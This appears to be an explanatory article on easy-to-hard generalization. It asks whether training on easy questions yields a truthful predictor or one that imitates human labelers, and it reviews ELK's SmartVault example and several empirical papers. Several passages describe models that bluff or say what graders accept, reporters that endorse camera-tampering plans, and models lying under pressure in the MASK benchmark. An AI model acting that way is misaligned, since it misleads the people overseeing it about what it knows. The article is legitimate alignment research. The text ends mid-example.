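# Easy-to-hard generalization and whether training selects truthful or human-imitating predictors

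## Two predictors that fit the same training answers

Easy-to-hard generalization is how well a machine-learning model performs on hard test questions after training only on easy ones. It matters most for language models, programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of human writing, because the people who train them can supply reliable answers to some questions but not others. Anyone with an atlas can check a model's answers about capital cities. But the people who write the training answers (the labelers) will get many harder questions wrong, such as whether a long mathematical proof is correct or why a complicated trading strategy makes money. The developer may be unable to tell which of their answers are wrong.

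*Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*, a 2021 proposal by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), puts such questions on a scale of difficulty. People can answer the easiest questions quickly and the next with careful thought. On harder ones, even careful people make mistakes that a very thorough analysis would catch, and people never get the hardest ones right. Training can cover every step except the last. Christiano added that models usually generalize best from many varied examples, but this scale has only a few steps, so a model has few similar jumps to learn from before the final one.

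Christiano's *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* describes the naive training strategy, which is to train a model on questions that people answer reliably and hope that it also answers other questions well. Christiano thought a model might naturally learn to answer honestly, since there may be a simple way to translate what it has learned about the world into ordinary language. But a model might just as naturally learn to predict how a person would answer, which also gives a low training loss. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists among them expected sufficiently capable models to generalize honestly.

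### How a language model comes to answer questions

A language model is a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. Training lowers the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the target outputs. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. In pretraining, the target is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from books and the web. The resulting model continues a text as its writer probably would have, whether or not that continuation is true. *Article review discovering latent knowledge Burns Ye et al* gives the extreme case of a model that outputs a denial, in Danish, that it speaks Danish, because the denial was the more probable continuation.

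Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller and more specific set of examples, such as questions paired with the answers they want. A user can also steer a model without changing its parameters by putting a few solved questions, called in-context examples, in the prompt (the text that the model receives). Zero-shot prompting means posing the question with no solved examples. A reward model learns from people's ratings or comparisons of earlier answers to score new ones, and developers use its scores to train another model or to pick the best of several outputs. The scores directly track human approval, but they track truth only as far as the raters could recognize it.

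A linear probe uses a model's activations instead of its text. Researchers record these activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes a statement, and fit a weighted sum of them that separates, for example, true statements from false ones. If the probe also works on new statements, the activations carry information about truth that a weighted sum can recover, regardless of what the model writes.

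### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard account of the two predictors. Its example is the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and many sensors and machines. A video model, which the report calls "the predictor", takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs through many possible action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people rate best.

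Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and footage of a diamond on its pedestal looks the same whether the diamond is there or a thief has tampered with the camera. But the video model can hardly predict the footage from a tampered camera unless it represents, in some form, that the tampering will happen. "Latent knowledge" in the title refers to this information inside the network.

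To get at it, the developers attach a reporter, a second output that shares the network's computation of what is going on and answers questions in English, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on answers from people who have seen the footage and the actions. To keep the questions easy, they let a weak AI operate the vault during training. This AI may sometimes try to tamper with a sensor, but only in ways obvious to anyone watching.

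To work out what the reporter might learn, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the video model and the human each use a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, and a probability for each value given the values it depends on. They acknowledge that no real network is this tidy, but they want a training method that works in every case, so a single simple failure is enough to rule one out. The human's net has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The video model's net may have no such variable, and might instead have one for every point in space, recording what is there.

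A truthful predictor, which the report calls the direct translator, answers with what its own knowledge implies is true. Here it would go through the points in space, find the diamond, check which of the human's options covers those coordinates, and answer accordingly. A human-imitating predictor, the report's human simulator, answers with what a given person or group would say or accept. It takes from the video model only the footage and the actions, works out what a person would conclude from them, and gives that as its answer. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* has a compact formula for an idealized version of the human it imitates:

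HumanAnswer(*q*, *ω*) = Answer(*q*, P(*s* | O(*s*) = *ω*))

Here *q* is the question, *ω* the observations, *s* a possible course of events, and O(*s*) what a person would observe if *s* took place. P(*s* | O(*s*) = *ω*) is the probability that someone with the human picture of the world assigns to each course of events after seeing *ω*, and the function Answer turns these probabilities into words. The right-hand side does not include the video model's other conclusions. A truthful predictor would use the same function Answer but apply it to different probabilities, translated from everything the video model has computed.

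| What happens | What the camera shows | Truthful predictor: is the diamond there? | Human-imitating predictor: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes it | Diamond | No | Yes |

The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares a case where the diamond is untouched with one where a hacked camera produces identical observations. Because the observations are the same, a human-imitating predictor must give the same answer in both cases, and only the truthful one can tell them apart. This matters when the answers guide the choice of actions. With a human-imitating predictor, a plan that fools the camera rates as highly as one that protects the diamond, so a search for highly rated plans will find the camera-fooling plan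 if it is easier to find.

### Why the training answers cannot choose

Both predictors have zero loss on the training questions. The labelers understood those scenes, so their answers were true, and the truthful predictor gives the same ones. The human-imitating predictor also gives those answers because it repeats the process the labelers used to produce them. Christiano and colleagues call this predictor the human simulator and describe it as "in some sense the correct way to produce labels".

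This holds for any finite training set. Write the loss of a model *f* on *n* questions as

L(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

where *xᵢ* is a question, *yᵢ* its label and ℓ the penalty for a mismatch. The model enters this sum only through its answers to the *n* training questions. Two models that agree on all of them have the same loss, however wildly they differ elsewhere. Twenty further yes-or-no questions allow 2²⁰ patterns of answers, over a million, and every one of them is compatible with a perfect training record.

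Taken alone, this argument proves too much, since it applies equally to every model that has ever generalized well. When several predictors fit the data, which one training finds depends on the design of the network, the behavior of gradient descent, and regularization, a family of techniques that discourage needlessly elaborate solutions. Researchers call the combined effect inductive bias. Christiano and colleagues are not worried about a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022 and then says "banana", because they expect realistic regularization to eliminate it. Human imitation is a more serious rival to truthful reporting because it is a coherent thing to compute, and they could not rule out that it is simpler to learn. They conclude that it is "not obvious which one gradient descent would find".

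Other predictors also fit the training answers. A commenter on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* observed that complete honesty, coherent but often inaccurate answering, and every degree of inaccuracy in between all fit the training data. A real model might be truthful about chemistry and imitate people about history. The truthful and human-imitating predictors are useful because they give opposite answers in cases we can specify beforehand.

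The tie also depends on perfect labels. Suppose a training set has 10,000 questions, and the labelers share a false belief that makes their answers to 50 of them wrong. The truthful predictor matches 99.5 percent of the labels and the human-imitating predictor matches all of them, so training favors imitation. Random slips do less harm, because knowing how the labelers think is little help in predicting them. Christiano and colleagues mostly set errors aside. They see several promising ways to reduce them, and they argue that if training favored the truthful predictor on perfect labels, it would still do so under some small error rate, though how small is an open question. For example, they note that if 10,000 examples were enough to train an honest reporter, it could tolerate an error rate significantly below one in 10,000.

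Wording causes a subtler bias. A question usually has many correct answers in English, and a loss that rewards matching the labeler's sentence also rewards modeling the labeler. Christiano and colleagues suggest a more lenient rule that penalizes an answer only when a person judges it unambiguously worse than an alternative. That removes the advantage of mimicking someone's phrasing, but a model can still do well by producing whatever the judge will accept. In *A naive alignment strategy* Christiano named this more general behavior the instrumental policy, a policy that answers well only because good answers get a low loss. The definition of the human-imitating predictor includes the words "or accept" to cover this behavior.

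### Questions on which the two disagree

Lightning can strike the same place twice, and it hits tall towers many times a year, but many people believe the saying that it never does. Asked whether it can, a truthful predictor that has learned the relevant facts will answer yes, while a predictor that imitates believers in the saying will answer no. This is a disagreement question, meaning one whose true answer differs from the answer the imitated humans would give. The hacked camera example involves another.

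Whether a question can distinguish a human-imitating predictor from a truthful one depends on which humans the predictor imitates. Meteorologists find the lightning question easy, so a predictor that imitates them would correctly answer "yes", just as a truthful predictor would.

A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because the model may not know the right one. Christiano and colleagues therefore count a failure only if the model understands the question, its answer is unambiguously wrong, and it knows better. They have no formal definition of "knows" but offer informal signs. Some feature of the network's computation should track the fact in question, and that tracking should be part of why the network predicts well. A model that correctly completes an engineering text about repeated lightning strikes on a mast, and then denies that lightning strikes the same place twice, comes close to meeting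 this standard.

### Accuracy, honesty and acceptability

An answer is accurate if it matches the world, honest if it matches what the model believes, and acceptable if the people who ask or grade will consider it correct. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes an honest model as truthful to the best of its knowledge, and a lie as a statement the model believes to be false. Discussions of "truthful" models often conflate these three properties, which is harmless on easy questions because one answer usually has all three.

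Honesty and accuracy can differ on the lightning question. A model that has absorbed the saying that lightning never strikes the same place twice, and repeats it, is honest but wrong. A model that has better information but repeats the saying because its users like to hear it is wrong and dishonest, and its users are just as satisfied. A model that has absorbed the saying but answers "yes" because science quizzes reward that answer is accurate but dishonest. The truthful predictor is defined by honesty, so it can be wrong wherever its information is poor, while a human-imitating predictor can be accurate on a whole benchmark if the people it imitates would have answered the questions correctly.

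Acceptability is the easiest of the three to train for, since judging it requires no knowledge of the answer. In an example from Christiano's 2021 proposal, English speakers ask a model whether the author of a French sentence is angry or sad. If the model replies with the French for "angry", they can tell that something is wrong. If it replies that a particular word suggests sadness, they can tell that this is the right kind of answer, but they can't check whether it is true. Rewarding such replies removes the nonsense but, according to Christiano, leaves both models that tell the truth and models that have learned to bluff well.

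Honesty is harder to measure, because researchers must first establish what the model believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) ask a model a question in a neutral setting, treat the reply as its belief, and then pressure it to say something else. They count a contradiction as a lie, which, as Anthropic notes, avoids questions about deceptive intent. Across the models available in early 2025, larger ones were more accurate but no more honest, and most of the leading models scored well on truthfulness benchmarks but still lied substantially under pressure. This is good evidence that a model can be accurate in practice without being honest, but it bears less directly on the two predictors, because the neutral reply is only an output. A model that gave the popular answer about lightning in both settings would count as honest, even if its activations represented the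 correct answer.

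## The case that easy supervision draws out the truth

A language model that has read college chemistry textbooks may already have most of the knowledge it needs to answer college chemistry questions. If so, a developer who has no reliable college-level answers might not need to teach it any chemistry. A few easy questions that anyone can mark could be enough to show the model that its task is to answer correctly, and it would then also do so on questions nobody can check. If this optimistic reading of easy-to-hard generalization is right, a model given only easy examples should score about as well on hard questions as one given hard examples.

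Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tested this prediction in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*. They divided questions with known answers into easy and hard ones, then pretended that nobody could label the hard ones. Newer models have long surpassed the 2023 models they used, but researchers still debate their results.

### What counts as easy and hard

They used four datasets. ARC contains multiple-choice science questions from grades 3 to 8 in American schools. MMLU-STEM-5 is a subset of the MMLU benchmark, with 1,143 high-school and 603 college questions in mathematics, physics, biology, chemistry and computer science. StrategyQA contains yes-or-no trivia questions that require combining several facts. GSM8k contains grade-school arithmetic word problems that take up to 11 steps to solve.

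Difficulty can mean several things, so Hase and colleagues measured it in seven ways, as far as each dataset allowed. Six of the measures are human ones:

- the school grade
- an expert's rating from 1 to 3
- the cognitive skill a question requires, from remembering a fact to evaluating an argument
- the number of words in the question
- the length of the answer
- the number of reasoning steps

For the seventh measure, the researchers trained several models of about 7 billion parameters on growing amounts of data and counted a question as hard if these models, on average, gave the correct answer a low probability. This imitates a situation in which a weak judge cannot label questions that a stronger model might be able to answer.

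For most measures they discarded a middle band to separate the easy questions from the hard ones. In ARC, for example, grades 3 to 5 were easy and grade 8 was hard, and in GSM8k problems with two or three steps were easy and those with six or more were hard. The measures correlated only weakly with one another, which makes sense because a question about an obscure fact can take no reasoning, while one about well-known facts can take a lot.

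Their main model was Llama-2 with 70 billion parameters (70b). They also tried its 7b and 13b versions, a version tuned for chat, and two models from other companies, Qwen-72b and Mixtral-8x7b. They fitted the models to the examples by putting eight or ten solved questions in the prompt, by training a linear probe to pick the best answer option, or by fine-tuning with QLoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The last two methods used only 160 training questions, because MMLU-STEM-5 has 603 college questions and most of them had to stay in the test. For StrategyQA and GSM8k, the models mostly wrote out their reasoning before answering.

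### The Supervision Gap Recovered

To express the result as one number, Hase and colleagues defined the Supervision Gap Recovered (SGR), the share of the gain from training on hard data that training on easy data also achieves:

SGR = (Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

All three terms are scores on hard test questions. "Unsupervised" is a model's score without any solved examples, "Easy" is its score after easy examples, and "Hard" is its score after hard ones. Suppose a model gets 50 percent of the hard questions right without examples, 58 percent after easy examples and 60 percent after hard ones. Easy examples raise the score by 8 points and hard examples raise it by 10, so the SGR is 80 percent.

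The ratio becomes unreliable when hard examples add little. If hard examples had raised the score only from 50 to 52 percent, and easy examples had raised it to 51.6, the SGR would still be 80 percent. But test scores vary by chance, and an error of one point in the "Easy" score would move the SGR to 70 or 90 percent in the first case and to 30 or 130 percent in the second.

This affects the published figures. The table gives Hase and colleagues' estimates and 95 percent confidence intervals for Llama-2-70b with examples in the prompt.

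| Dataset and measure of difficulty | Hard test questions | SGR on hard test questions | SGR on all test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, school grade | 1,588 | 96% ± 10 | 100% ± 9 |
| ARC, expert rating | 1,588 | 98% ± 36 | 96% ± 8 |
| ARC, cognitive skill | 1,588 | 100% ± 20 | 98% ± 8 |
| MMLU-STEM-5, high school or college | 603 | 97% ± 59 | 100% ± 27 |
| StrategyQA, reasoning steps | 427 | 72% ± 93 | 87% ± 32 |
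| GSM8k, reasoning steps | 333 | 79% ± 60 | 98% ± 39 |

The paper's main result is that all six estimates for hard questions lie between 70 and 100 percent. For ARC by school grade, the interval is narrow enough to rule out any large loss from using easy examples. For StrategyQA, it is so wide that the true value could be zero. Hase and colleagues call the results statistically significant, but the MMLU-STEM-5 and StrategyQA estimates each have a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The case is stronger than any single estimate suggests, because the estimates are all positive and those for the full test sets are more precise. However, the full test sets include easy questions, which matter less here.

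The "Hard" score is also a modest ceiling, because it comes from ten hard examples or 160 hard training questions. An SGR near 100 percent therefore means that a small easy set raises the score about as much as an equally small hard set. Thousands of correct college answers might teach a model things that neither small set could.

### How far the result holds

With examples in the prompt, easy and hard examples worked equally well for ARC and MMLU-STEM-5. With QLoRA, the SGR stayed between 70 and 100 percent for ARC, MMLU-STEM-5 and StrategyQA. It was near 100 percent on MMLU-STEM-5 for every size of Llama-2 from 7b to 70b, so larger models in that range were no harder to supervise with easy questions.

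GSM8k was the weakest case. A model that had seen only two- and three-step problems lost some accuracy on problems with six or more steps. But easy examples worked as well as hard ones across the whole GSM8k test set, because they prepared the model better for the easy and medium problems. The baseline is also unusual. Llama-2-70b solved 4.8 percent of GSM8k problems with no worked examples and 56.2 percent with eight. Much of that jump probably comes from seeing how a solution should look, which a two-step problem shows as well as an eight-step one. If so, even the 79 percent in the table is weaker evidence of mathematical skill than it seems.

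Hase and colleagues then tested whether hard labels are worth their extra cost. They assumed that a hard label costs twice as much as an easy one and compared linear probes trained on the same budget, with sets of 10 to 320 questions. More often than not, the larger easy set gave better accuracy on hard questions. In a second experiment, on MMLU-STEM-5, they gave hard training questions twice as many wrong labels as easy ones. Easy data worked better once 10 percent of the easy labels and 20 percent of the hard labels were wrong. These error rates are realistic, since by the estimates they cite, experts get about 90 percent of MMLU questions right and at most 72 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

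They also widened the difficulty gap between training and testing. On college questions, the SGR was 74 percent when the examples in the prompt came from 8th grade and 57 percent when they came from 3rd grade. The other two ways of fitting also showed some decline, so it is probably real, but its cause is hard to identify. The 3rd- and 8th-grade questions come from ARC, while the high-school and college questions come from MMLU. Moving from high-school to 8th-grade examples therefore changes the subjects and the style of question as well as the difficulty. Moving from 8th to 3rd grade avoids this problem because both sets come from ARC, but the loss in accuracy is small. Across all of MMLU-STEM-5, ten examples raised accuracy by about 8.5 points, from 48.3 to 56.8 percent. If the gain on college questions was similar, 17 points of SGR amount to one and a half points of accuracy, or about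 nine of the 603 questions.

Another worry is that the models may have seen the test questions in pretraining. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out, and Qwen-72b's results on StrategyQA suggested that it had been trained on that dataset. If a model had memorized the answers to hard questions, easy examples would be enough to elicit them.

### Why ten easy examples might be enough

Because ten third-grade questions contain no college chemistry, Hase and colleagues conclude that the chemistry was already in the model and that the examples elicited it. They hypothesize that easy data does this "in a hardness-invariant way", meaning that the difficulty of the examples makes little difference to how much of the model's knowledge they bring out.

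They suggest that the examples might encourage the model to answer from an internal representation of truthfulness, since some studies with linear probes have found signs of one. Truth is the same property in a third-grade question as in a college one, so a model that had learned to pick the true answer on easy questions would not need to learn anything new for harder ones. On this account, training on easy questions produces a truthful predictor.

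The results rule out some of the other predictors that fit easy training answers. A model could learn from third-grade questions to answer like a third-grader, or it could learn a trick that works only on simple questions, such as choosing the most familiar word. Both would fail in college physics. What Llama-2 learned from the easy examples also correlated with correct answers at the college level. But the experiments measured accuracy against labels that were all written by people, so it remains a conjecture that the model reports what it holds true.

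A more modest explanation is that the examples only teach the format of the task. Without examples, a model may have the information needed to answer a multiple-choice question but still fail to answer in the expected way. To test this, Hase and colleagues had ChatGPT write trivially simple questions in the same format, such as which of cheese, apple, carrot and bread is usually yellow, and put these in the prompt instead. If the examples taught only the format, these questions would have worked as well as any others, but they did not. Accuracy on hard questions varied with the difficulty of the examples, and in three of four comparisons the best set of examples beat the others by a statistically significant margin.

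This answers the objection about format, but it also counts against the hypothesis it was meant to defend. If the difficulty of the examples made no difference, easy ones, such as questions about the color of cheese, should have brought out the model's knowledge of college chemistry too. An even odder result came from StrategyQA, where hard examples did not help Llama-2-70b at all on hard questions when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

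Hase gave a more detailed account in a later interview with Daniel Filan, *Peter Hase on LLM Beliefs and Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. He estimated that the trivial prompts explained "probably somewhere around half" of the effect, but called the measurement noisy. He thinks the examples both direct the model toward true answers and indicate which skills to use, such as college-level biology. Questions about the sky and dogs' legs can serve the first purpose as well as any others, but the second requires examples from the right field. That would explain why trivial questions fall short and why third-grade science examples help less with college science than high-school ones do.

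Hase also said in the interview that models generally did better on hard questions when they were given more clean, easy examples, and when they were fitted more closely to those examples. This favors the optimistic reading. If the easy labels had favored a predictor that differs from the correct one on hard questions, a closer fit should at some point have lowered the scores on those questions, but it didn't over the range tested. That range was small, though, and a rival predictor that agrees with the test labels at every level of difficulty would not have lowered the scores either.

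The datasets may also have been unusually favorable. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, point out that evaluations of this kind often use balanced training sets, questions to which the model can give a well-defined answer, and data in which nothing stands out more than truthfulness. They built datasets each lacking one of these features. None of the standard techniques they tried, including training on easy questions, reliably did well on any of them.

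### Judges trained on easy problems

Hase and colleagues trained models to produce answers. A developer can also train a model to judge answers, and there are reasons to expect judging to generalize better from easy problems to hard ones. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, and the individual steps of a long proof may be no harder than those of a short one.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tried this on MATH, a set of competition problems with five difficulty levels. They called levels 1 to 3 easy and levels 4 and 5 hard, and used solutions and labels only for the easy problems. Their generators, the models that write solutions, were 7b and 34b versions of Llemma, an open model for mathematics. Their evaluators were reward models that score each step of a solution, the final result, or both.

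The simplest way to use an evaluator is to have the generator attempt a problem many times and then choose among the attempts. Majority voting picks the most common answer, while weighted voting counts each attempt in proportion to the evaluator's score. Suppose two attempts arrive at 12 with scores of 0.1 and 0.2, and a third arrives at 15 with a score of 0.6. Majority voting picks 12 and weighted voting picks 15. If the evaluator can recognize good reasoning on problems harder than any in its training, weighted voting should beat majority voting on those problems.

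It did, and the advantage was larger on hard problems than on easy ones. Choosing among 1,024 attempts, the 34b models reached 52.5 percent on MATH500, a test set of 500 problems from all five levels, without using any labels for hard problems. With majority voting over 256 attempts, generators of that size trained only on easy solutions reached at most 46.0 percent. The comparison is rough because the numbers of attempts differ, but Sun and colleagues also plot the two methods at equal numbers of attempts, and weighted voting still scores higher.

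From this they conclude that evaluators generalize from easy to hard better than generators do. The evidence is indirect. The evaluator's larger advantage over majority voting on hard problems shows that it remains useful there, but majority voting also fails more often on those problems, which leaves more room for improvement. The generators also did fairly well. After fine-tuning on easy solutions alone, the 34b generator solved 24.8 percent of the test problems on the first attempt, against 25.6 percent after fine-tuning on solutions from every level. With a second, better set of solutions, the scores were 32.2 and 35.4 percent.

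Sun and colleagues also used the evaluators in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat attempts that earn a high reward. An evaluator can reward attempts at hard problems for which the developer has no answers. The table shows results for 7b models giving one answer per problem. Both rows labeled PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, start from the model in the first row.

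| Training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO on easy problems, rewarding correct final answers | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO on all problems, with rewards from the easy-trained evaluator | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Fine-tuning on solutions from all levels | 51.7% | 13.7% | 31.4% |

The score of 34.0 percent beat the best earlier result for reinforcement learning with labels at every level, 33.0 percent. But most of the improvement is on easy problems. The percentages imply that 262 of the 500 test problems are at levels 4 and 5, so the rise from 14.9 to 16.0 percent on those levels is a rise from 39 solved problems to 42. With another algorithm, iterative DPO, the model also reached 34.0 percent after training only on easy problems, and its score on levels 4 and 5 fell to 10.7 percent when hard problems were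 added to the training. The voting results are therefore much better evidence that evaluators generalize to hard problems than the more widely quoted 34.0 percent.

A smaller experiment on programming problems had a similar result. Sun and colleagues trained evaluators on introductory problems and used them to choose the best of 16 programs. By the stricter of two measures, a 34B model's accuracy rose from 6.0 to 10.7 percent on interview-level problems and from 1 to 3 percent on competition problems. There were only 100 competition problems, so the second increase represents just two more correct solutions.

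### Difficulty for people and difficulty for models

The strongest empirical challenge comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They suspected that earlier results looked good partly because human difficulty ratings do not isolate the questions that are hard for models, so they ranked questions only by which models answered them correctly.

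For this they used item response theory, which testing agencies use to work out the difficulty of exam questions and the ability of students from the same set of answers. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that language model *j* answers question *i* correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θⱼ* − *βᵢ*))

where *θⱼ* is the ability of the model and *βᵢ* the difficulty of the question. When the two are equal, the probability is 50 percent. When ability exceeds difficulty by 2, it is about 88 percent, and when it falls short by 2, about 12 percent. A fitting procedure looks for the abilities and difficulties that best explain all the right and wrong answers together. Kordi and colleagues took the answers from a public leaderboard, with more than 4,000 models for each dataset. The ranking of questions hardly changed when they refitted it with a random quarter of the models.

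They sorted the questions in each of six benchmarks into ten equal bins, from easiest to hardest. The benchmarks were ARC, GSM8k, the hardest level of MATH, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), and two collections of reasoning problems, BBH and MuSR. They then fine-tuned seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on one bin at a time and tested each on the other nine.

Training helped most on the difficulty bins next to the training bin, and the benefit shrank as the gap grew. A 14b model fine-tuned on the easiest MMLU-Pro questions improved on neighboring bins, but its performance dropped quickly from about the middle of the difficulty scale. Across large gaps, models sometimes scored lower than they had before training, whether they were trained on easier or harder questions than those tested. On BBH, training on the hardest questions made models worse at easy ones. Training barely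 changed scores on ARC, and on GSM8k transfer was moderate for the Qwen models but slight for the Llama models. Kordi and colleagues conclude that earlier studies, including those of Hase and Sun, may have overestimated easy-to-hard generalization.

The two groups disagree partly because they measured different things. Kordi and colleagues compare each model before and after training, but they have no score for a model trained on some questions from a bin and tested on others from the same bin, so an SGR can't be calculated from their results. If training on easy questions doesn't improve performance in the hardest bin, training on other questions from that bin might not have improved it either.

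The two studies also started with different kinds of model. The main results of Hase and colleagues concern a base model, which has had no training in answering questions, while Kordi and colleagues used models already trained to follow instructions. If easy examples work by getting a model to use what it knows, they would help less with a model that already does so. Fine-tuning could also make such a model worse. On MATH, all the models got significantly worse when trained on the solutions supplied with the dataset, so Kordi and colleagues had to use solutions written by similar models instead. Some of the negative scores elsewhere may likewise reflect a change in the style of the answers.

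But the most important difference is in what "hard" means. On most benchmarks, Kordi and colleagues found little or no correlation between difficulty for models and the human measures. The highest correlations were 0.56, for answer length in MATH, and 0.49, for number of steps in GSM8k. One third-grade question is about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. It is in the hardest tenth of ARC questions for models, and both Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B got it wrong. A postgraduate question about a method for depositing thin films is in the easiest tenth of its set for models.

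Other work finds a closer relation in some fields, though never a very close one. *RIDE* (2025) compared 35 models on 2,000 mathematics questions and found a correlation of −0.52 between a standard human rating of difficulty and the models' accuracy. So models get fewer questions right among those that humans rate as harder, but the rating is a poor guide to whether they will get a particular question right. For school tests, *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) reports rather low correlations between the probability that a model answers correctly and the share of students who do. Hase and colleagues also saw accuracy fall as difficulty for humans rose. This is compatible with weak correlations, since averages over hundreds of questions can show a clear trend that single questions mostly do not follow.

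Difficulty for people determines which questions a developer can label, while difficulty for models determines which questions a model is likely to get wrong, with or without help. The hope is that easy-to-hard generalization will work on questions that are hard for people but that the model can answer, like the one about thin films. Ranking questions by models' success alone puts the thin-film question in the easy group and the rolling-ball question, which any teacher can mark, in the hard group.

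So Kordi and colleagues refute the claim that training on easy questions makes a model good at hard questions of every kind. That claim is too broad a reading of the finding that small sets of human-easy questions are about as useful as small sets of human-hard ones, which their result does not refute. Their result is also roughly what the elicitation hypothesis predicts, since the hardest bin contains the questions that most models fail, and examples cannot elicit knowledge a model lacks.

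This does not completely settle the matter, because the SGR in Hase and colleagues' experiments also stayed high when they ranked questions by their model-based measure. However, they used 7B models to rank questions for a 70B model, which may be able to answer many of the questions that the smaller models get wrong. They also split the questions into only two groups with a gap between them, while Kordi and colleagues compared ten groups. No one has yet combined the two approaches by testing questions that vary in difficulty for people but are equally difficult for the tested model. In the interview, Hase said he had hoped to find out which kind of difficulty matters most, but too many things changed at once in the available data.

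### When the skill is missing

Filan raised the concern that if easy examples work only because the model could already do the task, the experiments may be weak evidence about a future system that has to do something new. Hase replied that he finds the results encouraging for a very capable model that already has the skill and needs only a little help using it. For a truly novel task, he thinks a better guide is older research in which neural networks often failed to combine familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. He also acknowledged that human values might carry over less well than biology does, since pretraining may put less pressure on a model to learn them.

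Reinforcement learning experiments from 2026 mostly fit this distinction. In *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026), a 7B model trained only on easy quantum field theory problems improved from 39.4 to 54.1 percent on easy problems, from 26.7 to 43.2 percent on medium ones, and from 0.3 to 1.2 percent on hard ones. Training therefore helped mainly on the levels of difficulty where the model could already solve some problems.

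*POPE* (2026) reports a similar failure when easy problems are mixed with hard ones in training. A model trained on 256 problems of each kind at first solved more of the hard problems than one trained on the hard ones alone, but its progress soon stalled and it ended up solving fewer. Practice on easy problems did not help it find its first correct solutions to hard ones, and without a correct solution, training has nothing to reward.

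The positive results tend to come from tasks where the hard problems use the same procedure as the easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on simpler planning problems and tested them on more complex ones. Every training method except plain fine-tuning on solutions helped, and reinforcement learning helped most. Training carried over much less well when the same procedure appeared in a different representation. This is another reason to be careful with the fall in SGR on college questions, which changed in style as well as difficulty. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) reports gains of up to 12.1 percent in mathematical reasoning from a method that starts with a small amount of easy labeled data and has the model improve itself over several rounds, but it gives no separate figure for hard problems.

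How well a model generalizes to harder problems also depends on which easier problems it trained on. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies small artificial reasoning tasks whose length can be set exactly. Training on a mixture of shorter problems led to good accuracy on longer ones that never appeared in training, and it worked better than training on the long problems directly. But training on very short problems alone failed. Developers' situation is closer to training on the mixture, since only the last step on Christiano's scale of difficulty is beyond human labelers.

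## The case that a human-imitating predictor would score the same

Scores on ARC, MMLU-STEM-5 and MATH come from comparing a model's answers with answer keys written by people. People who write school and college tests are usually right, so a truthful predictor and one that imitates these people usually give the same answer.

The argument can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Researchers can score a model only on questions whose answers they know.
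2. They know these answers because people worked them out, or checked and accepted them.
3. On such questions, the answer a competent person would give is therefore nearly always true.
4. A truthful predictor and a human-imitating predictor that draw on the same knowledge give different answers only on disagreement questions.
5. So the two predictors get nearly the same score, and a high score is hardly evidence for one over the other.

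A truthful predictor and a human-imitating one can differ in test accuracy by at most *d*, the share of questions they answer differently. When *d* is small, the scores are weak evidence for either one, so someone who thought truthful reporting twice as likely as imitation before seeing the scores should think about the same afterwards.

Researchers on the optimistic side acknowledge the limit. Hase and colleagues note that they could only use "datasets where humans have reliably labeled the data", and that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 pairs of data distributions, with one in each pair for training and a different one for testing. Each pair stands in for the step from questions people can check to questions they cannot. But researchers know the answers in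 both halves of every pair, and Clymer and colleagues concede that models can achieve "strong performance on all of the tasks we use by imitating human judgements".

The second premise has exceptions. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing models on tasks where they already outperform people, such as predicting the next word of a text. The text shows which word came next, so nobody has to judge the answer, and people often guess wrong. A researcher could train a model on easy questions and then ask it, in plain English, which of two words came next. This would supply any number of disagreement questions. But pretraining already teaches models to predict the next word, so a good result might not carry over to questions about chemistry or cameras.

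### A thousand questions, twenty of them informative

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and the people being imitated are right on 980 and share a false belief on the other 20. A truthful predictor works out the true answer to 80 percent of the questions. An equally competent human-imitating predictor works out what the people would say on 80 percent of them.

The truthful predictor gets 800 questions right. The human-imitating predictor gets 784 of the 980 ordinary questions right. On 16 of the 20 disagreement questions, it correctly predicts the popular answer, which is false. On the other four, it fails to predict the popular answer, and the table is based on the assumption that it gives some other wrong answer.

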